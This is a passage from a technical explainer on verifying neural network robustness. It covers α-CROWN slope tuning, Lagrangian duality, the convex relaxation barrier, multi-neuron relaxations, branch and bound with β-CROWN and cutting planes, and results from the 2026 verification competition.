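Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes. With several hidden layers, L contains products of slopes from different layers and is generally not concave in them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a global maximum.

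### Why the best slopes match the triangle relaxation

Suppose for now that the hidden bounds are fixed. With one hidden layer, the argument is short. When a neuron's coefficient is negative, both back-substitution and the linear program put its activation on the chord. When the coefficient is positive, the linear program puts the activation at max(0, z), and this is the largest value that αz takes for α between 0 and 1. The two methods therefore work with the same function of the input x and the slopes α, but in a different order:

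- linear program: the minimum over x of the maximum over α
- back-substitution with the best slopes: the maximum over α of the minimum over x

The function is affine in the input x for fixed slopes, and affine in the slopes for fixed x, so the order of minimisation and maximisation makes no difference by the minimax theorem. For functions like this on boxes, the theorem is a form of linear programming duality.

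For deeper networks we need the dual of the triangle program, with multipliers μ and τ for a neuron's two lower lines and λ for its chord. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints, so L never exceeds the value of the linear program. By duality, the best multipliers reach that value. At the optimum either λ is 0 or both μ and τ are, so these multipliers are those of a back-substitution with some slopes α. Tuning the slopes can therefore recover everything that back-substitution loses by keeping only one lower line.

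As before, the argument requires the earlier constraints to keep z between l and u. Hidden bounds computed from the same relaxation, by back-substitution or by linear programs, always meet this condition.

### Tuning the hidden bounds too

A linear-programming solver needs l and u as fixed numbers, because the chord multiplies z by u/(u − l) and the problem would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. α-CROWN can let l and u vary. It computes the hidden bounds by back-substitution as well, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and the gradient includes this dependence.

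This can make α-CROWN tighter than the linear program. For example, suppose we add the second ReLU layer to the small network again, so that y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d). With α = 1 in the first layer, the hidden bounds are [−2, 3] for s and [−3, 3] for d, and the upper bound on y is 5. The linear program with these hidden bounds also gives 5. Every neuron is on its chord, so changing the slopes in the final pass has no effect. But if we recompute the hidden bounds whenever α changes, the upper bound on y is 4 + α for α between ½ and 1. Lowering α to ½ narrows the hidden bounds to [−1, 3] for s and [−2, 2] for d, and the upper bound on y falls to 4.5.

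Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on a real network. A simple rule set the initial slopes, and the resulting bound was far below the value of a linear program that used the same hidden bounds. Within 200 steps of tuning, the bound exceeded that value, and a new linear program with the tuned hidden bounds gave only a slightly tighter bound.

This comparison favours α-CROWN because the first linear program used loose hidden bounds. If we also solve linear programs for every hidden bound, layer by layer, the result is always at least as tight as α-CROWN's. Narrower hidden bounds give smaller triangles, so by induction each layer's linear programs give ranges that lie within α-CROWN's. However, α-CROWN is faster than this procedure.

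Xu and colleagues report that their method is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a single linear program. Their timed experiments use the bounds inside a branch-and-bound search, so the times below are for deciding a property completely. They tested properties of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per run. The older method, BaBSR, computes its bounds by linear programming. Both methods use the same basic rule to choose which neuron to split.

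| Network and properties | Average time, BaBSR | Average time, α-CROWN | Timeouts, BaBSR | Timeouts, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 523 s | 12 s | 0% | 0% |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s | 634 s | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 375 s | 50.3% | 8.5% |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 82 s | 54.0% | 1.6% |

Much of the difference comes from hardware. Back-substitution runs well on a graphics processor, where α-CROWN bounded hundreds of subproblems at once. Linear-programming solvers can't do this.

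Tuning all the hidden bounds still takes a lot of computation. The best slopes depend on the quantity we want to bound, so each hidden bound may need its own set. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons each, the last hidden layer alone has 500 lower and 500 upper bounds. Each bound can have up to 2,500 slopes from earlier layers, which makes up to 2.5 million slopes for that layer. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers therefore compute the hidden bounds once at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and then tune only the final bound. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the hidden bounds can take ten seconds for every subproblem in a search.

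### Keeping the exact equation and charging for violations

All the methods so far replace the activation function with inequalities. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, keep the exact equation but allow the variables to violate it at a price. If x enters a layer, z is its pre-activation and x′ leaves the activation function, they add two terms to the quantity we want to minimise:

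μ·(z − Wx − b) + λ·(x′ − σ(z))

Each multiplier in μ and λ can have either sign, because an equation can fail in either direction. We then form a Lagrangian relaxation by minimising the sum over all x in S, all z within their hidden bounds, and all activations, without requiring the equations to hold.

When the variables come from an actual run of the network, both added terms are 0 and the sum equals the network's output. The minimum also covers other values of the variables, so it is at most m for any choice of multipliers. As with α, we can improve the multipliers step by step and stop at any time.

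To see how this works in the small network, take the upper bound on s = a1 + a2, where we subtract the added terms and maximise. The activations a1 and a2 have no limits of their own, so the maximum would be infinite unless both λ multipliers equal 1, which cancels them. What remains is

[ReLU(z1) − μ1·z1] + [ReLU(z2) − μ2·z2] + μ1(x1 + x2) + μ2(x1 − x2).

Let both multipliers equal μ, between 0 and 1. Each bracket is convex in z, so its maximum on [−2, 2] is the larger of its values at the ends, 2μ at z = −2 and 2 − 2μ at z = 2. The last two terms add up to 2μ·x1, which is at most 2μ. With μ = 0 the total is 4, the interval bound. With μ = ½ it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. No other multipliers, equal or unequal, give less than 3, so the best bound is the same as with the triangle relaxation.

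The hidden bounds affect this method as well. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) points out that requiring z to lie between l and u doesn't change the original problem, where z already lies in that range, but tightens the Lagrangian relaxation. If we knew only that z1 and z2 lie in [−4, 4], the best bound on s would be 5.

Keeping ReLU exact gives no better bound than relaxing it to the triangle, because once the multipliers are fixed, we minimise over each neuron separately. For each neuron, we minimise a linear function of (z, ReLU(z)) with z between l and u. Over the whole triangle, a linear function always has a minimum at one of the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the ReLU graph, so the minimum over the graph equals the minimum over the triangle.

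### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues prove this in general with two theorems. Both assume that S is convex and that all the methods use the same hidden bounds.

The first is a strong duality theorem, by which the minimum of the relaxed problem equals the maximum of its dual. It requires the lower and upper bounding functions to have a finite Lipschitz constant between l and u, so their steepness is limited. For ReLU networks on a box, the relaxed problem is a linear program, and linear programming duality already gives this result. The theorem is useful for curved functions such as tanh.

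The usual proof of strong duality relies on Slater's condition, which here would require a point that strictly satisfies all the inequalities. Salman and colleagues give examples where no such point exists. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is −1 for every input and its hidden bounds are [−1, 1], the only feasible point is the left corner of the triangle, where the upper and lower lines meet. Their proof avoids the condition by showing that shifting all the constraints slightly lowers the minimum by at most a fixed multiple of the shift.

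The second theorem states that the best bound from the Lagrangian relaxation of Dvijotham and colleagues equals the best bound from the dual of the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation. The condition is that each activation layer is "non-interactive", meaning that no two of its outputs depend on the same pre-activation. Any activation function that acts on each neuron separately meets this condition, and max pooling meets it only if the windows don't overlap.

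The proof has two steps:

- The dual of the relaxed problem has two multipliers for each neuron, one for the lower function and one for the upper, and neither can be negative. If both are positive, subtracting the smaller from both never makes the bound worse, because the upper function is never below the lower one. One multiplier that can have either sign is therefore enough, just as in the Lagrangian relaxation.
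- For a given multiplier, the minimum over a neuron's graph equals the minimum over the graph's convex hull. For ReLU this is the argument about the corners of the triangle. For other functions, Salman and colleagues use the Fenchel–Moreau theorem from convex analysis.

Together, the theorems show that the tightest relaxation, its dual and the Lagrangian relaxation all give the same bound. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max pooling with non-overlapping windows. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the equivalence for ReLU.

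Salman and colleagues call this number a convex relaxation barrier, because no method in their framework can give a tighter bound. The framework includes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the method of Wong and Kolter. The barrier also applies to the later α-CROWN, but not to methods that constrain several neurons jointly or to the tighter inequalities in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020).

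The Lagrangian route still has practical advantages, since the search for multipliers has no constraints and we can stop it at any time. For these reasons, Salman and colleagues recommend it over solving the relaxed problem directly when the activation functions are curved. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) presents a later method and claims that it improves on both this Lagrangian relaxation and off-the-shelf solvers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a search using the later method's bounds averaged 628 seconds on the hard properties of the base network, about as long as α-CROWN, but took nearly three times as long as α-CROWN on the deep network.

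### The barrier in the small network

For the upper bound on s in the small network, the barrier is 3. Tuning α can't lower it, because the bound uses the chords of both activations and not the lower lines. The true maximum is 2, but none of these methods can prove that s stays below 2.5, however long we run them.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, trace this kind of looseness to the box of hidden bounds. They show that α-CROWN's best lines would lose nothing on a layer if its pre-activations could take every combination of values in the box, and that the loss arises because many of these combinations are impossible.

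In the small network, the pairs (z1, z2) that real inputs produce form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box around it has twice the area and includes the point z1 = z2 = 2, where s would be 4. When we substitute back to the inputs, we evaluate the two chords only on the diamond, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The bound can't reach 2 because the chords must also be valid at the corners of the box, which lie outside the diamond.

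Ehlers's method and CORA both relax each neuron separately, but they proved the limit on s because they narrowed the hidden bounds by assuming a violation. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the barrier depends on the hidden bounds.

### Measuring the barrier on trained networks

A relaxation that is loose on a two-neuron example might still be tight enough on real networks. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle relaxation exactly and compared three procedures:

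- LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's algorithm, with the fixed slope u/(u − l) for all bounds.
- LP-LAST takes its hidden bounds from LP-GREEDY but solves the final linear program exactly.
- LP-ALL solves a linear program for every hidden bound as well, which gives the tightest result in their framework for ReLU networks.

The linear programs took more than 22 CPU-years to solve. There were about 100 million jobs, each taking on the order of seconds, and those for neurons in later layers took longer. The researchers estimate that the jobs for a 10,000-neuron network on ten images would take about 11 days on a single processor.

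The first experiment used the MNIST test set and measured robust error, the share of images for which the network misclassifies some input within ε of the image. A PGD attack gives a lower bound on this share, and the share of images without a certificate gives an upper bound. Salman and colleagues also ran an exact solver for up to an hour per image. These are some of the results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

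| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | at least 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| On PGD-attacked images | 0.1 | at least 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | at least 13.4% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

The second row is direct evidence of the barrier, since the exact solver certified 65.6% of the images and LP-ALL only 38.4%. At least 27% of the images are therefore provably robust, but no method in the framework can certify them. Moving from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL closed between 18% and 26% of the gap to the true robust error, depending on where that error lies in the solver's range.

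The gap is much smaller for the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, because this training tends to produce weights for which the relaxation is tight.

In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the minimum adversarial distortion, the largest ε for which no allowed change alters the predicted class. They tested ten architectures on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks ranged from two hidden layers of 100 neurons to nine hidden layers of 500, and included convolutional networks of different widths and depths. For most architectures they trained one network normally, one on PGD-attacked images and one with Wong and Kolter's bounds. They used ten images from each dataset because LP-ALL required so much computation.

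For each image, a certificate at some ε gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The table shows averages over the ten images for five of the networks.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | Attack | Attack divided by LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | on attacked images | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.155 | 1.8 |
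| MNIST, small convolutional | with bounds | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | on attacked images | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.129 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |

Using the median gap for each network, Salman and colleagues conclude that on MNIST the attack's ε is 1.5 to 5 times the certified ε for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with bounds. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.5 to 2 times the certified ε. Their full results vary slightly more. For example, the factor for LP-GREEDY is above 6 on two MNIST networks, although it stays below 5 for LP-ALL.

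The gap between certificate and attack overstates the looseness if the attack missed a smaller successful change. The exact solver in the first experiment removes this doubt for two small networks, but the second experiment had no exact solver. The search for ε also had a 5% tolerance for the two slower procedures. On several networks, the averages for both are almost exactly 5% above LP-GREEDY's, so small differences between the procedures are not reliable. Neither problem changes the main finding, since solving the relaxation exactly usually raised the certified ε by 5% to 40%, while the attack's ε was often more than twice the certified one.

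### The maximum of two numbers

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that we cannot always avoid the barrier by building a different network that computes the same function, even when that function is as simple as the maximum of two numbers.

One way to compute the maximum of p and q is

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

If p and q both lie in [0, 1], then p − q lies in [−1, 1], and the chord gives ReLU(p − q) ≤ (p − q + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is therefore (p + q + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at p = q = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Interval bounds give 2. A more symmetric network,

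(p + q)/2 + ReLU(p − q)/2 + ReLU(q − p)/2,

has the same bounds, 1.5 and 2.

The theorem covers every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum, however wide or deep. Each has some box of inputs on which the triangle relaxation doesn't give the exact range. The proof is by contradiction and reduces a supposed exception to a network with only one ReLU layer. This network has the form b + v·p + w·q + k·ReLU(p − q), where b, v, w and k are constants, and a direct argument shows that the triangle relaxation cannot bound it exactly.

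Since the triangle is the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU neuron, the result also applies to intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly. The maximum is convex and never decreases when an input rises, so a function of several inputs can have both properties and still be hard to bound. The 2023 paper finds no such fundamental limit for piecewise linear functions of a single input.

The theorem rules out exact bounds, but not bounds that come arbitrarily close. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* builds on an earlier result about networks that approximate a continuous function instead of computing it exactly. For any continuous function on a box and any tolerance, there is such a network for which even the interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range. The result guarantees only that such a network exists, and ordinary training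 may not find it.

Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can give exact bounds for some networks that compute the maximum. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these relaxations also fail to give exact bounds for some ReLU networks.

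## Constraining neurons jointly and splitting into cases

In the small network, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can bring the upper bound on s below 3 when z1 and z2 both have hidden bounds [−2, 2]. One way past this limit is an inequality that contains both neurons. The sum |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is always twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, it follows that

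a1 + a2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This is the true maximum of s. Adding the two chords gives the same inequality, except with a 2 where the joint constraint has a 1.

### Groups of neurons: k-ReLU and PRIMA

To find such inequalities automatically, Singh and colleagues proposed k-ReLU in 2019, which Mao and colleagues, in their paper on multi-neuron relaxations, call the first method of this kind. It relaxes up to k unstable neurons of a layer together. For z1 and z2, it works as follows:

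1. Bound z1, z2, their sum and their difference. In the small network this gives the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2.
2. Cut the diamond into four pieces, one for each on/off pattern. ReLU is affine on every piece.
3. Compute the convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains all four pieces together with their activations.

The hull has five corners, at the pre-activations (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 0). We can check a linear inequality on the hull by testing it at the corners. The joint constraint above holds with equality at the first four corners and with strict inequality at the last.

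The amount of computation grows quickly with k. A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ pieces, and step 1 needs bounds on 8 combinations of the pre-activations for two neurons and 26 for three. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. k-ReLU limits the computation by using small groups and only some of the possible groups. PRIMA, a later method, also replaces the exact hull with an approximation computable in polynomial time, and it supports other activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

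Constraining unstable neurons jointly doesn't always help. The network q + ReLU(p − q), which computes the maximum of p and q, has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation. For p and q in [0, 1], the upper bound remains 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

### One neuron and all its inputs

For this network, it helps to relate the neuron's activation to p and q separately instead of to their difference. Both of these inequalities hold everywhere in the box:

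ReLU(p − q) ≤ p and ReLU(p − q) ≤ 1 − q.

Adding q to the second gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact. Mao and colleagues extend the argument to the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1] by taking the maximum of two at a time.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues developed this idea in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which describes the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU neuron whose affine map takes inputs from a box. In the small network, this relaxation includes a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these inequalities gives s ≤ 2, so the relaxation also proves the limit, even though each inequality contains a single neuron. For the two-layer network y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d), the inequality ReLU(d) ≤ 2 − a2 gives y ≤ a1 + 2 ≤ 4. This bound is also exact, whereas the chords gave 4.5.

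The drawback is that the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Consider a neuron that adds up 20 inputs, each in [−1, 1]. For each of the 184,756 ways to choose 10 of them, the activation is at most the sum of (xi + 1) over the chosen inputs, because each of the other 10 adds at most 1 to the pre-activation.

We don't need to list all the inequalities, though, because the tightest at any point is the one for the 10 smallest inputs, and we can find it without trying the others. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a similar search takes linear time for any weights. Their linear-programming method therefore starts with few inequalities, solves the program, adds the inequalities that the solution violates most and solves it again.

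### Why joint relaxations are still incomplete

Suppose we could afford the exact convex hull of every layer, with all its neurons in one group. Mao and colleagues prove that even this relaxation gives the wrong bound for some networks. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and begins with

- z1 = −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5
- z2 = −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5

After ReLU, the possible activations (a1, a2) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute |a1 − 1| + |a2 − 1|. The smallest output over this set is 1.

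The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains both tips also contains this point. The output there is 0. Later constraints can't exclude the point, because each of them relates only neighbouring layers and the point is a perfectly good input for the layers that follow. The lower bound is therefore at most 0 instead of 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as we like. (In our small network, the possible activations fill a triangle without spikes, which is already convex.)

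Relaxing several consecutive layers together would solve this example, but not the general problem. Mao and colleagues insert layers that copy their inputs between the two parts of the network, until no constraint spans both parts. The construction works against relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, and it extends to sigmoid and tanh. A relaxation that spans the whole network is exact, but finding it is as hard as the original problem.

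They also show that layer-by-layer hulls become exact if we append a small network that clips the output to its true range. This proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network for which these hulls are exact, but it doesn't help with certification, because we would need to know the true range to build the clipping network.

### Branch and bound

Splitting into cases makes any of these relaxations complete. Branch and bound alternates between bounding a case and splitting it:

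1. Start with one case that covers all of S.
2. Compute a lower bound L for the case. If L is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and replace the case with two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
4. Continue until every case is closed or an attack finds a counterexample.

The cases together cover S, so the property holds if we can prove it in each one. A neuron that we have split is stable in both new cases, so it needs no triangle relaxation. These steps bound s, using chords for the neurons we have not yet split.

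| Case | Upper bound on s | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | x1 + 2 | 3 | split z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | close |

Three final cases are enough to prove that s is at most 2. Solving the network exactly took four cases, one for each on/off pattern, but here we can prove the bound for z1 ≤ 0 without splitting on z2.

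We can also split the input box. Cutting the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5 gives three smaller boxes, on which the chords bound s by 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. All three bounds are below 2.5, which proves that limit. With thinner boxes the bound gets closer to 2 but never reaches it. Splitting neurons ends after finitely many steps, but splitting inputs may not if the true minimum is exactly 0.

Input splitting works best on networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues, which have five inputs. Verifying these networks' properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided all 186 of these instances in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. PyRAT, one of the three, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

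### Split conditions in back-substitution

Back-substitution needs one change to benefit fully from a split. The condition z ≥ 0 determines which line to use for the neuron and also excludes part of S, but the final step of the backward pass still minimises over all of S.

When both neurons are on, s = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, and minimizing this over the whole square gives a lower bound of −2. The true minimum in this case is 0, because x1 cannot be negative. The bound is looser than before the split, when the slope α = 0 gave 0.

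β-CROWN, a method in the verifier α,β-CROWN, adds the condition to the pass with a multiplier β that cannot be negative:

- In the case z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the expression we want to minimise.
- In the case z ≤ 0, it adds βz.

Either change can only lower the expression inside the case, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The backward pass lowers the neuron's coefficient by β if the neuron is on, or changes it from 0 to β if the neuron is off. With the same β for both neurons, the expression in the example becomes 2(1 − β)x1. Its minimum is −2|1 − β|, so β = 1 gives the exact answer.

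Like the best slopes, the best multipliers depend on the property, and gradient ascent can improve both together. An extra step sets any negative β to 0. By linear programming duality, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the triangles and the split conditions, if both use the same hidden bounds. After we split every unstable neuron, no relaxation remains, so this bound is exact for the case. If this bound is still negative, the case contains a real counterexample.

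### How the number of cases grows

Each split can turn one open case into two, so n unstable neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases. Choosing the right neurons to split often avoids this, but not always.

To see why, take m copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs s. The true maximum of this sum is 2m, and we want to prove that the sum stays below 2m + 0.5. With chords, a copy contributes 3 to the bound until we settle it by fixing one of its neurons as off or both as on. It then contributes 2, or 0 if both neurons are off. So in a case where no copy has both neurons off, a single unsettled copy raises the bound to at least 2m + 1, and we can't close the case until we settle every copy.

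In each copy, three on/off patterns have at least one neuron on, and a case that settles the copy can contain only one of them. Choosing one of these patterns per copy gives 3ᵐ combinations. A final case that contains one of these combinations can't fix both neurons of any copy as off, so it must settle every copy and can't contain a second combination. The proof therefore needs a separate final case for each combination, whatever the order of splitting. For m = 20, that is about 3.5 billion cases for a network with 40 ReLUs. The joint constraint bounds each copy by 2, which proves the same limit without any splits.

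Mao and colleagues have a general result about the worst-case number of final cases. This number is never higher for a relaxation that uses the exact hull of each layer than for single-neuron relaxations, and it is sometimes exponentially lower. The comparison assumes that the single-neuron method splits until every neuron is stable, whereas practical verifiers stop as soon as the property is proved. It also leaves out the computation needed to bound each case, which is far greater with exact hulls.

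They add that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations. This claim is too strong, because α,β-CROWN can already combine splitting with inequalities that involve several neurons.

### Cutting planes

These extra inequalities are called cutting planes, or cuts, a term from integer programming. An exact formulation of a ReLU network gives each unstable neuron an indicator δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

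- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z
- x ≤ uδ
- x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If we let δ take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program equivalent to the triangle relaxation. A cut is an additional linear inequality that excludes some of the fractional solutions but none of the solutions in which every δ is 0 or 1. The joint constraint on a1 and a2 is an example.

GCP-CROWN adds cuts to back-substitution in the same way that β-CROWN adds split conditions. Each cut has a multiplier that cannot be negative, and the pass adjusts the coefficients of every variable in the cut. The variables can be pre-activations, activations or indicators from any layer. If we add the joint constraint with a multiplier γ between 0 and 1 and use chords for what remains of a1 and a2, the upper bound on s becomes

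(1 − γ)(x1 + 2) + γ(x1 + 1) = x1 + 2 − γ.

Its maximum falls from 3 at γ = 0 to the true value of 2 at γ = 1. The calculation needs no linear-programming solver, so it runs on a graphics processor.

Useful cuts are hard to find. GCP-CROWN gets them from a general-purpose mixed-integer programming solver, which may not return any within the time limit on large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method that instead derives cuts from the cases that the search has already closed.

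Suppose a closed case had p neurons fixed as on and some others fixed as off. No input that violates the property can have this combination, so the remaining search can exclude it:

(sum of δ over the neurons fixed as on) − (sum of δ over the neurons fixed as off) ≤ p − 1.

In the small network, closing the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 gives the constraint δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0, which rules out only the combination δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 0.

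A cut with fewer neurons excludes more cases. The condition z2 ≤ 0 alone is enough to bound s by 2, so we can drop z1, and the cut becomes δ2 ≥ 1. The second neuron must then be on in every remaining case. To find conditions it can drop, BICCOS scores each split neuron by its influence on the bound. It also searches many shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts.

Unlike ordinary cuts, these exclude real runs of the network, such as the run on input (−1, 0), where δ2 = 0. Excluding them is sound because the search has already proved them safe. Ehlers's method relies on the same reasoning when it assumes a violation.

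The original GCP-CROWN also could not handle cuts after later splits had turned their indicators into constants. Rewriting the cuts for each case would take too much time, so BICCOS adds multipliers for the fixed neurons, which lets all cases share one set of cuts. Zhou and colleagues report that the search can produce hundreds of useful cuts, including on image classifiers for which the mixed-integer solver was too slow.

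NeuralSAT, another verifier, similarly learns from closed cases through conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique for logical satisfiability problems. This technique records each failed combination of choices as a logical clause. The inequality above is such a clause written in linear form.

### Tightening the hidden bounds in each case

A split or a cut can also narrow the hidden bounds of other neurons. Recomputing these bounds by back-substitution for every case takes too long, so *Clip-and-Verify* reuses the linear bounds that the search has already computed. It discards inputs that those bounds prove safe and tightens the hidden bounds over the rest.

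The case z1 ≥ 0 in the small network shows the idea. Its bound was 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, so an input can violate the limit of 2.5 only if 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 is at least 1.5. Since neither input exceeds 1, this requires x1 ≥ 2/3 and x2 ≥ 0. On that smaller box, z2 lies in [−1/3, 1] instead of [−2, 2], and the new chord is 0.75·z2 + 0.25. The bound becomes

s ≤ z1 + 0.75·z2 + 0.25 = 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.25 ≤ 2.25.

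This closes the case without splitting z2, so two final cases prove the limit instead of three.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's own estimate that Clip-and-Verify can reduce both problem size and total running time by more than 50% on stability proofs for neural controllers. The team chose this example, and the savings may be smaller elsewhere.

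### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition tests complete tools, so it measures the combined effect of bounds, splitting, cuts and attacks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. The best tool on a benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so the highest possible score is 2,400. These are the first nine places.

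| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
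| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The last column includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark of sentence classifiers, which reduced its score there to 0 although it had decided 89% of the instances correctly. If those 86 runs had timed out instead, NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines nearly all the methods described so far: optimised slopes, β multipliers, cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It decided 3,164 instances, or 94%. In the extended track, which had six less widely supported benchmarks, it received credit for all 245 instances.

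Vibecheck came close with similar methods, including zonotopes, slope optimisation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, but this is weaker evidence of soundness than it may appear, because the competition penalises a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample.

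SuperSimple shows how much can be proved from bounds without splitting. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The difference varies greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
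| Distribution shift on digits | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Networks with added unstable neurons | 28 | 96 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 14 | 59 |
| Object detection | 8 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0 | 127 |

The zero on CIFAR-100 is partly due to selection, because the proposers had removed the instances that CROWN could verify. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU, so splitting and cuts don't explain all of the difference.

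The benchmark with added unstable neurons consists of solved instances whose networks were rewritten to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. The two leading tools still decided all 120 instances. Those two tools, as well as NeuralSAT and Bright, also decided all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes random logical satisfiability problems with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but these instances were evidently not close to the worst case.

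There were 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, so we can only compare the two years' scores as shares of the maximum. α,β-CROWN stayed at 98%, while PyRAT fell from 77% to 76%, NeuralSAT from 89% to 72%, and CORA from 62% to 44%. These shares depend on which benchmarks and rival tools took part, and a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it doesn't support, so they don't measure progress. In both years, the organisers said the most successful tools used linear bound propagation on graphics processors within branch and bound.

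### What the tools could not decide

α,β-CROWN failed to decide 209 regular instances correctly, and 205 of them came from seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Undecided | Instances | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers | 77 | 200 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 40 | 200 | 100 s |
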